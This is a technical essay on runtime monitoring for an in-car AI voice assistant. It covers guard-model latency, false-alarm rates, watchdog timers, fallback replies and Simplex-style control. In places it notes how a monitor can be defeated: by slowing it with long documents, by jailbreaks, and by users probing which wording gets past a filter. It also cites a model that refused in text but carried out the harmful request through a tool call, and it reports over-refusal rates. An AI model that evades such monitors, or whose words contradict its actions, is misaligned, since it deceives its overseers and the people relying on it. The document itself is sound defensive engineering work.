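Speech makes the problem easier. At 150 words a minute, a voice takes about three seconds to speak ten tokens, so even a monitor that takes 0.8 seconds per sentence stays ahead of it. By the time the car has read the first sentence aloud, the monitor has cleared the first four. The driver notices only the delay before the first word. For a typical 60-token answer, that delay is 1.3 seconds if the car speaks each sentence once it is cleared, and 3.8 seconds if it holds the whole answer. The extra 2.5 seconds seem worthwhile, because they ensure that the car never speaks a sentence before the monitor removes a later one that qualifies it.

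For long answers, however, stopping an unsafe answer early also saves time. If the second sentence is unsafe, the overlapped schedule switches to the fallback after 2.1 seconds, while checking the whole response first delays the switch to 8.8 seconds. On the five benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, their guard stopped unsafe answers after 5 to 27% of the text on average. This saved between 64 and 451 tokens, which would take the car 3 to 23 seconds to generate.

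### What a monitor can tell from the first sentences

Averaged over those benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. It flagged about 80% at the first sentence, in which case the user sees none of the answer. When it flags the second sentence, the user has already seen the first.

Guards need special training to check unfinished responses. On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, where the text includes the main model's reasoning, three guards designed for complete responses stopped between 45% and 59% of safe answers at some point. The sentence-level guard stopped about 5%.

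Their software splits the text at commas as well as full stops, so its "sentences" average only ten tokens. It also splits at decimal points, which turns "take 0.5 tablets" into "take 0." and "5 tablets". On a screen the two pieces join up again, but if a voice pauses between them, the driver hears "5 tablets", which is ten times the dose. A spoken assistant therefore needs a more careful splitter.

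High early detection rates may also come partly from scoring the question rather than the answer. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) trained a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that scores every token, and found that its scores depended mostly on the question and little on the answer. In their first set of training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the first token, so the question alone nearly always gave the right label. When they tested the guard on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

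They then trained a copy on 106,043 new answers. Each safe answer was paired with an unsafe one, and about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. They averaged the copy's weights with the original's. Across six benchmarks, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The car needs this ability to judge answers, because the driver's question about a second tablet is the same whether the main model replies "yes" or "ask a pharmacist first".

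### Two models on one memory bus

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, propose a simple ratio for deciding whether a monitor can keep up when it checks every token:

ρ = *r*/*g*,

where *r* is the monitor's time per check and *g* is the main model's time per token. They are mainly interested in systems without a buffer, which show each token immediately while the monitor is still checking. If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token appears. If ρ is above 1, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 further tokens get out first, so a ratio of 2.5 exposes two.

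Their guards, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per check on H100 data-centre chips. A main model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so each guard finished a check in 0.24 to 0.97 of the time the main model needed to produce a token. These guards estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, instead of reacting only after harm appears in the text. A guard with a billion parameters stopped 92.9% of unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 5.5% entirely.

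If the user reads the text as it is generated, stopping by the end of the sentence is too late for runtime assurance. Even when the ratio is below 1, which means the monitor keeps pace, the user still sees the token that caused the alarm, and that token may be the "ten" in "take ten tablets". Preventing this requires a buffer that holds text back until it has been checked.

The data-centre timings also don't apply to a phone, partly because a data centre serves many people at once. On an H100, Lenin and colleagues' guard takes 22.2 milliseconds to score one token of one answer, but only 23.7 milliseconds to score one token in each of 64 answers. The 0.37 milliseconds per token in their summary is that 23.7 milliseconds divided by 64. A phone has one user, so it can't spread the time across many people's answers.

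The larger reason is that both models on a small device fetch their weights over the same memory bus. The car's memory delivers 30 GB a second, so a 1.5 GB main model takes 50 milliseconds per token. A 0.5 GB guard that runs at every token takes another 16.7. Its ratio is 0.33, which would be comfortable in a data centre where the guard has its own chip. In the car, the memory has to deliver 2 GB per token instead of 1.5, and the speed falls from 20 tokens a second to

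30 ÷ (1.5 + 0.5) = 15.

When both models are limited by the same memory, every token takes 1 + ρ times as long, so the 160-token answer takes 10.7 seconds to write instead of 8.

Measurements support adding up the bytes this way. *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on a small chip with 64 GB a second of bandwidth, generation slowed from 30.0 to 9.84 tokens a second as the model grew from 1.67 to 5.39 GB, nearly in proportion. The slowdown from a guard therefore depends on its size relative to the main model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ceiling of about 19 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a current high-end phone. The same 0.5 GB guard would lower that only to about 17.

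Moving the guard to another processor on the same chip has limited benefit. *Shared Context, Separate Engines* (2026) tested language models running on two processors that share one memory. In one test, the two together generated 73.3 tokens a second, 30% more than the 56.4 generated by the faster one alone. Separate memories might have nearly doubled the speed. On an Apple M4 Max, adding the second processor reduced throughput by 44.8% when each request had 1,024 tokens to read and eight to write. A guard's workload is similar, because it reads a lot of text and writes a very short verdict.

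Yu and colleagues' formula for overlapped checks treats the writing speed and the checking time as fixed, so it leaves out any slowdown from sharing the chip. If each 0.8-second check needed the whole chip, the main model would stop during the check, and the overlapped schedule would take 20.8 seconds, the same as pausing. A real device should take between 13.3 and 20.8 seconds.

Checking by sentence moves much less data over the bus, provided the guard keeps its intermediate results. The guard can then read ten new tokens while fetching its weights only once. Writing ten tokens and checking them once moves 15.5 GB, which allows a little over 19 tokens a second.

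### False alarms add up

Every additional check can stop a harmless answer, and the errors accumulate as they do when a main model retries after a rejection. If each check raises a false alarm 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 15% when each of 16 sentences is checked and 80% when each of 160 tokens is checked. To keep that chance at 1% for a whole answer of 16 sentences, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 1,600 times.

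Successive checks read mostly the same text, so their errors overlap and the true figure should be lower, though it can still be high. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) ran a single-pass guard after every sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, typically only 7% of the way through, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose the threshold to stop harmful answers early, and one that triggered less readily would lower both interruption rates.

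Many guards that check every token wait for two alarms in a row before stopping the text, a rule that Kavumba and colleagues also use in most of their tests. This filters out isolated errors but delays detection by one token, which doesn't matter if the text is in a buffer. But the rule can't stop a one-token answer, and "Yes" is a complete and dangerous reply to the driver's question. Lenin and colleagues therefore stop the text when either two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70 or a single token scores at least 0.975. Later harmless tokens can't cancel an alarm once it has gone off.

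Longer pieces help here as well as with the delay. Eight checks at 1% each give 7.7% instead of 15%.

### Monitors that write out their reasoning

Some guards generate a chain of reasoning before their verdict, which takes far too long on a small device to repeat for every sentence. Na measured one with 3 billion parameters that generates about 238 tokens per verdict. On a workstation graphics card, each verdict took 10.12 seconds, compared with 67.6 milliseconds for Na's own 2-billion-parameter guard, which gives a score without generating any text.

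In the car, a guard of that size would be as large as the main model. At 20 tokens a second, it would take 12 seconds to produce one verdict, longer than the main model takes to write the whole 160-token answer. Sixteen verdicts would take more than three minutes, even if the main model weren't using the memory at the same time.

Reasoning added little accuracy in Na's tests. On harmful answers, the single-pass guard scored an F1 of 77.3 and the reasoning guard 76.6. When the reasoning guard wrote a new chain of reasoning for the same text, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases, which suggests that the chain rarely decides the outcome. Its scores were also nearly all 0 or 1, so designers have almost no room to adjust the threshold. A monitor that runs many times per answer needs a low false-alarm rate, but with false alarms limited to 1%, the reasoning guard caught only about a tenth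 of the harmful answers it caught without that limit.

Na tested a single reasoning guard on standard benchmarks, where the harm is usually plain from the wording. Sadhu and colleagues found that reasoning did help models apply a written rule. Deciding whether it is safe to take a second tablet before driving is closer to applying a rule, so it would be a mistake to rule out reasoning altogether.

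A compromise is to reason only after an alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a guard with 0.6 billion parameters scores every token. When it flags one, a copy of the guard with a small add-on predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about it and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". On sensitive but harmless requests to GPT-4o, wrongful refusals fell from 28.37% with the original guard to 7.20%. Because the second verdict can overrule the first, the reasoning step can also let more attacks through, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% without it to 12.5% with it.

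The main model keeps writing while the second verdict is pending, so a device would have to hold back everything from the flagged token onwards. The guard's reasoning can run to 1,024 tokens. A 0.3 GB guard in the car could write at most 100 tokens a second, even if nothing else were using the memory, so the longest reasoning would take over ten seconds. Only users whose answers set off an alarm would wait that long, and some of them would otherwise have received a needless refusal.

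### Deadlines and late verdicts

Most of these times are averages, and a monitor that is fast on average can still be late. If 99% of checks meet their deadline and delays are independent, 15% of answers with 16 checks would contain at least one late check.

Check times on a phone aren't independent, because heat slows down many checks in a row. In Shekar and colleagues' tests, writing speed fell from 31.2 to 21.4 tokens a second as the battery warmed from 33 to 43 °C, though the later tasks also had longer answers. With identical prompts, the phone still slowed down by a factor of 1.7. If the car's chip slowed down that much, a 0.8-second check would take 1.35 seconds and the overlapped schedule would need 22.5 seconds instead of 13.3. Checks that met a one-second deadline on a cool chip would then all miss it on a hot one, and every answer would be rejected. Shekar and colleagues' software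 records the temperature with each measurement so that it can report separate speeds for a cool and a warm device. Designers should base the deadline on the warm device's speed.

Engineers who build brakes or flight controls calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on its chip. This is feasible for the rule monitors, since a lookup in a permission table takes a small, fixed number of steps. A guard model also does a predictable amount of arithmetic for a text of a given length, but the time this takes on a phone depends on what else is running. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) notes that other apps compete with a language model for memory bandwidth even when they use a different processor. The model can also slow the other apps, sometimes when its own speed hardly changes, so running a guard model might make the car's map stutter.

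The guard may not always answer in time, so the system needs a watchdog timer, a countdown that starts when a piece of text is ready for checking and stops when the verdict arrives. If it reaches zero, the switch hands over to the fallback. The timer must run in simple software or hardware separate from the monitor so that it still works if the monitor crashes. Sha's sorting program has the same protection against a fast sorter that never finishes.

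The switch must treat a late verdict as an objection. If it treated a late verdict as approval, anything that slowed the monitor, such as a hot battery, a large map download or a crash, would also disable it. An attacker could do this deliberately by giving the assistant a very long document that the guard has to read. If lateness counts as an objection, the same problems make the assistant apologize needlessly instead of giving unchecked answers. Drivers will find that annoying in hot weather, and a manufacturer will feel some pressure to relax the rule, but relaxing it would remove the guarantee when the device is under strain.

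The switch must also discard any verdict that arrives after the timer runs out, and match each verdict to the piece of text it applies to, for example by numbering the pieces. Otherwise a late approval of the fourth sentence could release the fifth.

Roboticists faced a harder version of this problem, because a flying drone can't stop in mid-air as easily as a draft can wait in a buffer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines a fast monitor with a slow one. The fast monitor uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, then compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful flights. It ran 20 times a second on a computer small enough for the drone to carry. If none of the earlier lists is similar, the system uses a large language model to decide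 whether the drone should carry on or land somewhere else, such as an empty field or a car park.

While the large model runs, the planner plots a route to each landing site and requires all the routes to be identical for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest time the model may take. The drone can therefore still carry out whatever the model decides within that time. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the landing site that the model chose. A planner that kept fallback routes but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

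Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen site, but the proof assumes the answer arrives within *K* steps. They allowed 1.5 seconds in the simulation. When they timed GPT-4 over a network with step-by-step reasoning, it took 18.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 seconds. A drone whose plan allowed only 1.5 seconds would reach the end of the shared route long before the answer arrived.

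For text, the holding buffer takes the place of the planner. While the buffer still holds the whole answer, a slow monitor only delays the answer. Once the loudspeaker has played the first sentence, any fallback has to make sense after what the driver has already heard.

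## What the system should do when the monitor objects

Like the brakes in the NASA example, a fallback must be safe no matter when it takes over. On a phone or in a car, it must also work offline, in whatever memory the main model and the monitor leave free. A better monitor can't make up for a fallback that doesn't meet these requirements.

### When a refusal is safe

For many harmful requests, a refusal is enough. If someone asks the car's assistant how to disable another car's brakes, a recorded "I can't help with that" leaves no one worse off and takes up a few kilobytes. After a false alarm, the user doesn't get an answer, but the refusal usually does no other harm.

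A refusal only preserves the current situation, which may already be dangerous. Suppose a car's red brake light comes on and the driver asks whether she can make it home. The main model drafts a reassuring answer, and the monitor rightly blocks it. The car says it can't help, and she keeps driving.

The monitor can also block a command halfway through an action. Suppose the designers add commands for removing and adding charging stops, and the driver asks to charge in Swindon instead of Reading. The car removes the stop in Reading, but the monitor blocks the next command because the model has named a charger that isn't on the map. If the fallback only apologises, the route is left without a charging stop.

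Refusing in words doesn't always stop the action. In their survey of voice agents, Wang and colleagues cite tests in which a model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through a tool call. The fallback therefore has to take over speech and tools together.

A bare refusal gives no help to a person in crisis, who may need it more than anyone. *The Goldilocks Zone*, which tested older chatbots on suicide-related queries, found that 19% of responses included a policy violation notice and only 24% gave a crisis line number. Chatbots have improved since then. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, nearly always in the first reply.

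### Stopping, fixed text and approved answers

The options below are ordered from easiest to hardest to assure before the product ships. The easiest to assure also tend to be the least helpful.

Stopping the action takes almost no computing power, but engineers have to show that the system is safe if nothing further happens. That holds for the temperature command but not for the charging stop. They can fix the charging stop by holding both steps until the monitor has passed both, or by storing an undo step before taking each one. Wang and colleagues recommend clear commit points, before which the system can still stop an operation, and ways to reverse the operation afterwards. They also describe a tamper-evident record that only the trusted software carrying out actions can write. The fallback needs a record like this to tell the driver truthfully whether a message went out, because the main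 model's account could be wrong.

Fixed text is the next easiest to assure, because experts can read every line in every language before the car ships. Two hundred recorded lines of six seconds each take about 2.4 MB at 16 kilobits a second. But each line has to suit every situation that might trigger it. "Don't take any more until you've asked a pharmacist" is good advice about antihistamines, but it could kill a passenger who is having an asthma attack and asks about another puff of an inhaler. A longer, less specific line would be safer and work in both cases: "I can't advise on medicines. If anyone is very unwell, stop and call the emergency number. Otherwise, ask a pharmacist before you drive."

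Stored text can also go out of date. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle mental health crises, recommends up-to-date databases of local helplines that include opening hours and eligibility. If a car has been offline for a month, its helpline information may no longer be correct. The car's designers could give each helpline number an expiry date, after which the car offers only the national emergency number.

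The wording of a refusal affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot replies. People reacted worst to a flat refusal. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a related topic drew somewhat milder reactions. "Partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details, cut negative reactions by more than half.

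But partial compliance, as the study defines it, is deliberately vague and doesn't tell the user that anything is missing. If the driver asks about a second tablet and hears some general facts about antihistamines, she may take that as a yes. The participants also preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with harmful intentions, so their ratings measure satisfaction, not safety. A plain refusal with a short reason seems better as a safety fallback.

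Blocking output without giving a reason can frustrate users. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users of the video generator Sora who complained about unexplained blocks and disappearing videos. Many objected to the secrecy rather than to moderation itself. Others treated the blocks as puzzles and looked for ways around the keyword filter, which is a reason not to tell users exactly which word triggered the block.

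On a phone screen, the way prewritten text appears also matters. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of showing the text as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. These were ordinary answers, not refusals, but a fallback that appears all at once may also seem less trustworthy than it is. The car doesn't have this problem because speech is always gradual.

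### Crisis messages

Prewritten crisis text can appear immediately. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number in a crisis. Two of those gave it two messages after the user indicated suicidal thoughts, and the user couldn't tap the number to call it. A prewritten message can include a button that dials the number.

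It is much less clear that people will press the button. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which none of the adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis reported using a crisis line, and some found the referral distressing. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) was frustrated by repeatedly being told to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. In all, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the chatbot. The study considers this less desirable than seeking help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

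A system with a single fixed reply would repeat it every time the monitor objected, much like the most persistent chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' audit, in which a simulated user turned down help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals on average, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was making that difficult.

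A device could do better with a short sequence of prewritten lines. The first would acknowledge what the person said and offer to dial. If they declined, the second would ask whether they were safe, and the third would ask what made calling hard. This needs only a small state machine, and clinicians could approve every line. But nobody has shown that it would lead more people to get help, and the fixed lines couldn't respond to the person's answers.

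### Retrieving an approved answer

With retrieval, the device stores a few thousand answers that experts have approved, finds the one whose question is closest to the user's, and reads it out unchanged. The answers take up a few megabytes, and a small model for comparing questions adds perhaps 20 MB. Pharmacists can check every answer in advance but not every match, so the device could read out an answer about adults taking antihistamines when the driver is asking about her four-year-old.

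Designers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum similarity, below which the car plays the fixed line. They can also begin each answer with a phrase that identifies the question it addresses, such as "For an adult who is about to drive". A driver who is listening carefully can then notice a wrong match.

### Letting the main model rewrite its draft

A rewrite can keep the useful part of an answer and needs no memory for another model. Guan and colleagues compared it with blocking, which replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model, safety-trained with DPO, before and after further training on harmless examples. A rolling probe scored each finished answer, with a threshold meant to stop 5% of safe ones. The attack figures are averages over two jailbreaks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts the system refused.

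| Stage | After an alarm | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | No action | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Before further training | Blocking | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| Before further training | Rewriting | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| After further training | No action | 0.500 | 0.108 |
| After further training | Blocking | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| After further training | Rewriting | 0.042 | 0.120 |

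Both methods restored nearly all the safety that the further training had removed. Rewriting caused slightly less over-refusal, but the difference was only 0.004, or one prompt in 250. This measure may understate the benefit of rewriting because it counts only refusals, not how useful the other answers were.

Blocking is the safer choice on a small device. Guan and colleagues found that the success of rewriting depended more on the model than the success of blocking did, and that rewriting worked well in their larger model. Their probe also read the activations of a separate 32-billion-parameter model, which no phone could run. In a test closer to phone size, they used Qwen3Guard to block answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though the guard was still larger than the main model. Blocking reduced the success rates of two jailbreaks from 0.185 to 0.022 and from 0.096 to 0.016,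 while over-refusal stayed at 0.404. Adjusting the main model's activations more strongly after an alarm was unreliable and sometimes made attacks more successful.

For the rewrite, the system instructs the main model to act as a safety editor. The model must treat the request and the draft as untrusted data, replace harmful content with a short refusal and perhaps a safe alternative, and keep whatever else is useful. In the procedure that Guan and colleagues describe, the model generates one more response, which replaces the draft.

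When the model rewrites a draft that the monitor rejected, the no-bypass rule requires the monitor to check the rewrite too. The same unverified model wrote it from the same misleading prompt, and telling the model to be careful doesn't guarantee that it will be. Each extra draft also gives unsafe text another chance to get past the monitor, so it makes sense to allow one rewrite and, if the monitor rejects that too, play the fixed text.

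If the car holds a 60-token answer until it has been checked, rewriting it at the same length also raises the driver's wait from 3.8 seconds to at least 7.6, not counting the time the model takes to process the editing instruction.

### Smaller models, servers and people

Engineers trust Sha's simple controller because they can verify it. Nobody can verify a language model, even one with only half a billion parameters, so if a small model took the controller's place, the monitor would have to check everything it wrote. The small model would need 0.25 GB at 4 bits per weight. It would be fast because the car's memory could supply its weights up to 120 times a second, enough for a 60-token answer in half a second. If it comes from a different developer, it may also avoid some of the main model's mistakes. The best use for it is probably to choose among approved answers instead of writing new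 ones.

When there is a connection, a model on a server can write better answers, but the user loses some privacy. The server model may also behave differently in the product than it did in tests. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compared chatbots' consumer apps with the programming interfaces that other companies' software uses. When chatbots answered high-risk prompts directly, they included a crisis referral 73.9% of the time in the apps and 64.4% of the time through the programming interfaces. A car maker would normally connect through a programming interface, so it can't assume that the model will behave as it does in the app.

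A person is the most capable fallback, because a pharmacist, mechanic or crisis counsellor can ask questions and use judgement. But designers can check in advance only that the device dials the right number. There may be no signal, nobody may answer, or the user may not want to talk. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had sought emotional support from a chatbot. Their most common reason for using one was that they didn't want to burden other people, and those with more severe problems were less keen on the chatbot escalating a crisis. This suggests that many would decline the call, though it doesn't show that escalation is wrong for them.

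The car can still offer a server or a person when one is available. But if either fails to respond before a timer expires, the system needs to fall back on a response stored on the device, which in practice means stopping the action and playing fixed text.

### A fallback for each objection

A car assistant with these options could match its fallbacks to objections as follows.

| What the monitor objects to | What the car does | What the driver hears |
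|---|---|---|
| A cabin temperature of 230 degrees | Leaves the temperature alone | "I haven't changed the temperature. What should it be?" |
| A send command without confirmation | Keeps the draft unsent | "Nothing has been sent. Shall I read you the draft?" |
| The new charging stop, after removing the old one | Restores the old stop | "I've kept your stop in Reading." |
| A harmful request | Nothing | "I can't help with that, because someone could get hurt." |
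| An answer about medicine | Looks for an approved answer | That answer, or the fixed line about medicines |
| An answer about a warning light | Reads the light's status from the car | "The brake warning light is on. Stop as soon as it's safe." |
| An answer to someone who mentions suicide | Starts the crisis sequence | An acknowledgement and an offer to dial |
| A later sentence, after speech has begun | Discards the rest of the draft | A closing line that the monitor has already checked |
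| Nothing, because its verdict is late | Discards the draft | "I can't answer that right now." |

The brake-warning row should take priority over every other row, including the one for late verdicts. The brake-warning row depends only on a signal from the car, so engineers can verify it as thoroughly as they can a permission table.

The other rows for free text depend on the monitor identifying the right kind of objection, and a learned monitor can confuse one kind with another. If someone says they want to take all their tablets, the monitor might classify this as a question about medicine. The fixed line about medicines should therefore be acceptable in a crisis too, which is another reason for it to mention the emergency number.

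Wang and colleagues allow any such fallback to do less than the normal system, but it must not gain authority, weaken privacy, skip a confirmation, lose track of where an instruction came from, or act on out-of-date information. In the car, this means a server model that takes over must not get access to the driver's calendar if the local model had none. A health question that the local monitor blocks must not go to a server without her permission. If the car enters a tunnel just after she approves "I'll be ten minutes late", the system must not send the message half an hour later when the signal returns.

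The simplest way to enforce this is to pass the fallback's commands through the same switch and permission table as the main model's, with some permissions removed. The restored charging stop needs this check too, because putting it back after the car has passed Reading would send the driver the wrong way.

### Black-Box Simplex and a closing line kept ready

In the original Simplex design, engineers have to verify the fallback controller before the system runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to use a fallback that nobody has verified. Their system checks a complete escape plan before it needs one:

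1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as with the car parked at the roadside.
3. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If conditions are uncertain, it works out every state that the machine might reach.
4. If the plan stays safe indefinitely, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

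The machine is provably safe if it starts with a safe plan in storage and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. At each step, it either follows the stored plan or replaces it with another that the checker has accepted, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. A second theorem concerns usefulness. The main controller's commands always go through if that controller always leaves a way out, the fallback always finds one, and the checker always recognises it.

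Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards one another across a circle, using neural networks meant to prevent collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly straighter routes and pass 1,600 feet apart.

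For a spoken answer, a closing line serves the same purpose as a stored plan. Before the car speaks a sentence, the monitor checks the answer so far, the new sentence and a possible closing line together. If they pass, the car speaks the sentence and stores the closing line. If the next sentence fails or its check doesn't finish in time, the car plays the stored closing line instead of going silent.

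If the first sentence is "Most adults can take one of these a day," the closing line might be "I can't tell whether you'd be safe to drive afterwards, so please ask a pharmacist first." With that ending ready, the car can start speaking before the main model has finished, and the driver will still hear the warning even if the monitor wrongly deletes a later sentence. The main model could write the closing lines or choose them from a stored list. At the reading speed of Shekar and colleagues' phone, a 15-token ending would add about a quarter of a second to each check.

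The safety proof doesn't carry over to speech, because a learned monitor sometimes accepts a bad ending, but it carries over much better to tool calls. Before removing the stop in Reading, the car can check a two-step plan that removes the stop and then restores it. It can use the offline map and the battery level to calculate whether it could reach a charger at each step. The checker is then ordinary code, and the main model can propose any change.

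### Handing control back

After the fallback has acted, the system has to decide when the main model may answer again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in traditional Simplex designs, the verified controller stays in charge permanently. That would be a poor design for an assistant, because a single false alarm would permanently stop the main model from answering.

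Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the main controller. Under the first, which they used for a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the system simulates the machine under the main controller for a set number of steps and returns control only if the monitor wouldn't object during that time. Under the second, which they used for a small rover, the system waits until the machine is a set distance inside the boundary where the monitor would take over. Returning control as soon as the monitor stops objecting could make the system switch back and forth, so both rules are stricter than that. The exact settings made little difference in their tests, and the settings don't affect safety as long as the monitor would accept the main controller's next command when the system returns control.

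A conversation can switch back and forth in the same way. Suppose a guard scores five successive drafts at 0.45, 0.52, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.46, with a trigger threshold of 0.5. The assistant alternates between answering and refusing, although the topic has hardly changed. The user will find this confusing and may learn which wording gets past the guard. If the system instead returns control to the model only after two consecutive scores below 0.3, it switches to the fallback at the second draft and stays there.

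The distance rule is therefore easy to copy for text, but the simulation rule is harder. While the fallback is answering the user, the main model can write a draft that the user doesn't see, and the monitor can score it. This looks only one answer ahead, because looking further would require predicting what the user will say.

The stricter rule should also be limited to free-text answers on the same topic, which need to stay with the fallback. If the driver has just asked about tablets and then wants directions to a pharmacy, the car should set the route immediately, since the permission table can check that command without the guard.

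Phan and colleagues also retrain the main controller while the fallback is in charge. The main controller keeps proposing commands, which the system doesn't carry out, and is penalised for those the monitor would have rejected. In a pendulum test, controllers trained this way never proposed an unrecoverable command in 1,000 runs, while those trained on the fallback's commands instead of their own rejected ones did so in every run. Retraining a language model on a phone isn't practical, but a manufacturer could use blocked drafts as bad examples when it trains the next version, if users agree to share them.

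Deciding when to return control to the main model is hardest in a crisis. In Nepal and colleagues' audit, the user eventually asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history. These messages would score as harmless, so a rule based on scores would soon return control to the main model. After that change of subject, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to the referral in 1.3% of conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99.3%. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. On a phone, one cautious option is to let the conversation move on but keep the button that dials the crisis line on the screen.

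## What aircraft certification asks of a monitor and a fallback

An aircraft maker has to convince an aviation authority that its monitor, fallback and rule for returning control are safe as a whole before it can use them, while a phone maker can choose all three without anyone's permission.

### Evidence before the first flight

Aircraft engineers traditionally show that every component is safe before the aircraft flies, an approach called design-time assurance. Under the ARP4754 guideline, they first work out what would happen if each function failed. The worst consequence sets the function's assurance level, and the software that performs the function must normally meet that level. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists what developers have to show at each level.

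| Level | Consequence of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
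| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | No minimum |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No minimum |

These levels determine what evidence DO-178C requires of how engineers wrote and checked a program. They are not failure rates, because rules for airliners allow a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a program for that long. Engineers write down requirements, trace the code to them and derive the tests from them. If the tests never reach some piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

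A neural network can't supply this evidence. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three industry engineers (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), explains why. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests reach doesn't help either, because every input passes through all the neurons, so one test can score 100%. To cover the rule that refuses temperatures above 28 degrees, engineers need at least one test in which it refuses and one in which it accepts, whereas any single sentence runs the whole program of a guard model.

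### Moving the evidence to the simple parts

Under ASTM's F3269-21, the main function can stay unassured. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the four assured parts around it must meet the assurance level that the main function would otherwise have needed. If the main function's failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the fallback must both meet level A. Runtime assurance therefore applies the same requirement to parts simple enough to meet it. ASTM also advises against using it to make up for a badly designed main function.

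The standard allows the fallback to accept only assured data, which is awkward for a voice assistant because the car's speech recogniser is a neural network and its transcript is therefore unassured. The fallback can still play a fixed recorded line, which doesn't need the transcript. Looking up an approved answer depends on the transcript, so it is a weaker fallback than it seemed.

The input manager can turn some unassured data into assured data by checking it, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees or comparing one sensor with another. But a wrong transcript is often a plausible sentence. If the driver says "no more tablets" and the recogniser writes "one more tablet", a range check won't detect the error.

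### Finding the coverage

ASTM gives a procedure for working out where the protection exists:

1. List every operating point, meaning every condition in which the aircraft is expected to operate.
2. For each fallback, find the points at which engineers can show in advance that it keeps the aircraft safe or restores the lost function.
3. For each monitor, find the points at which they can show in advance that it detects misbehaviour.
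4. Combine the fallbacks' points into one set and the monitors' points into another, and keep only the points that are in both.
5. Use the system only at those points.

In symbols, the coverage is

*D*ᴿᵀᴬ = (*D*ᴿ₁ ∪ *D*ᴿ₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*D*ᴹ₁ ∪ *D*ᴹ₂ ∪ …),

where each *D*ᴿ belongs to a fallback and each *D*ᴹ to a monitor.

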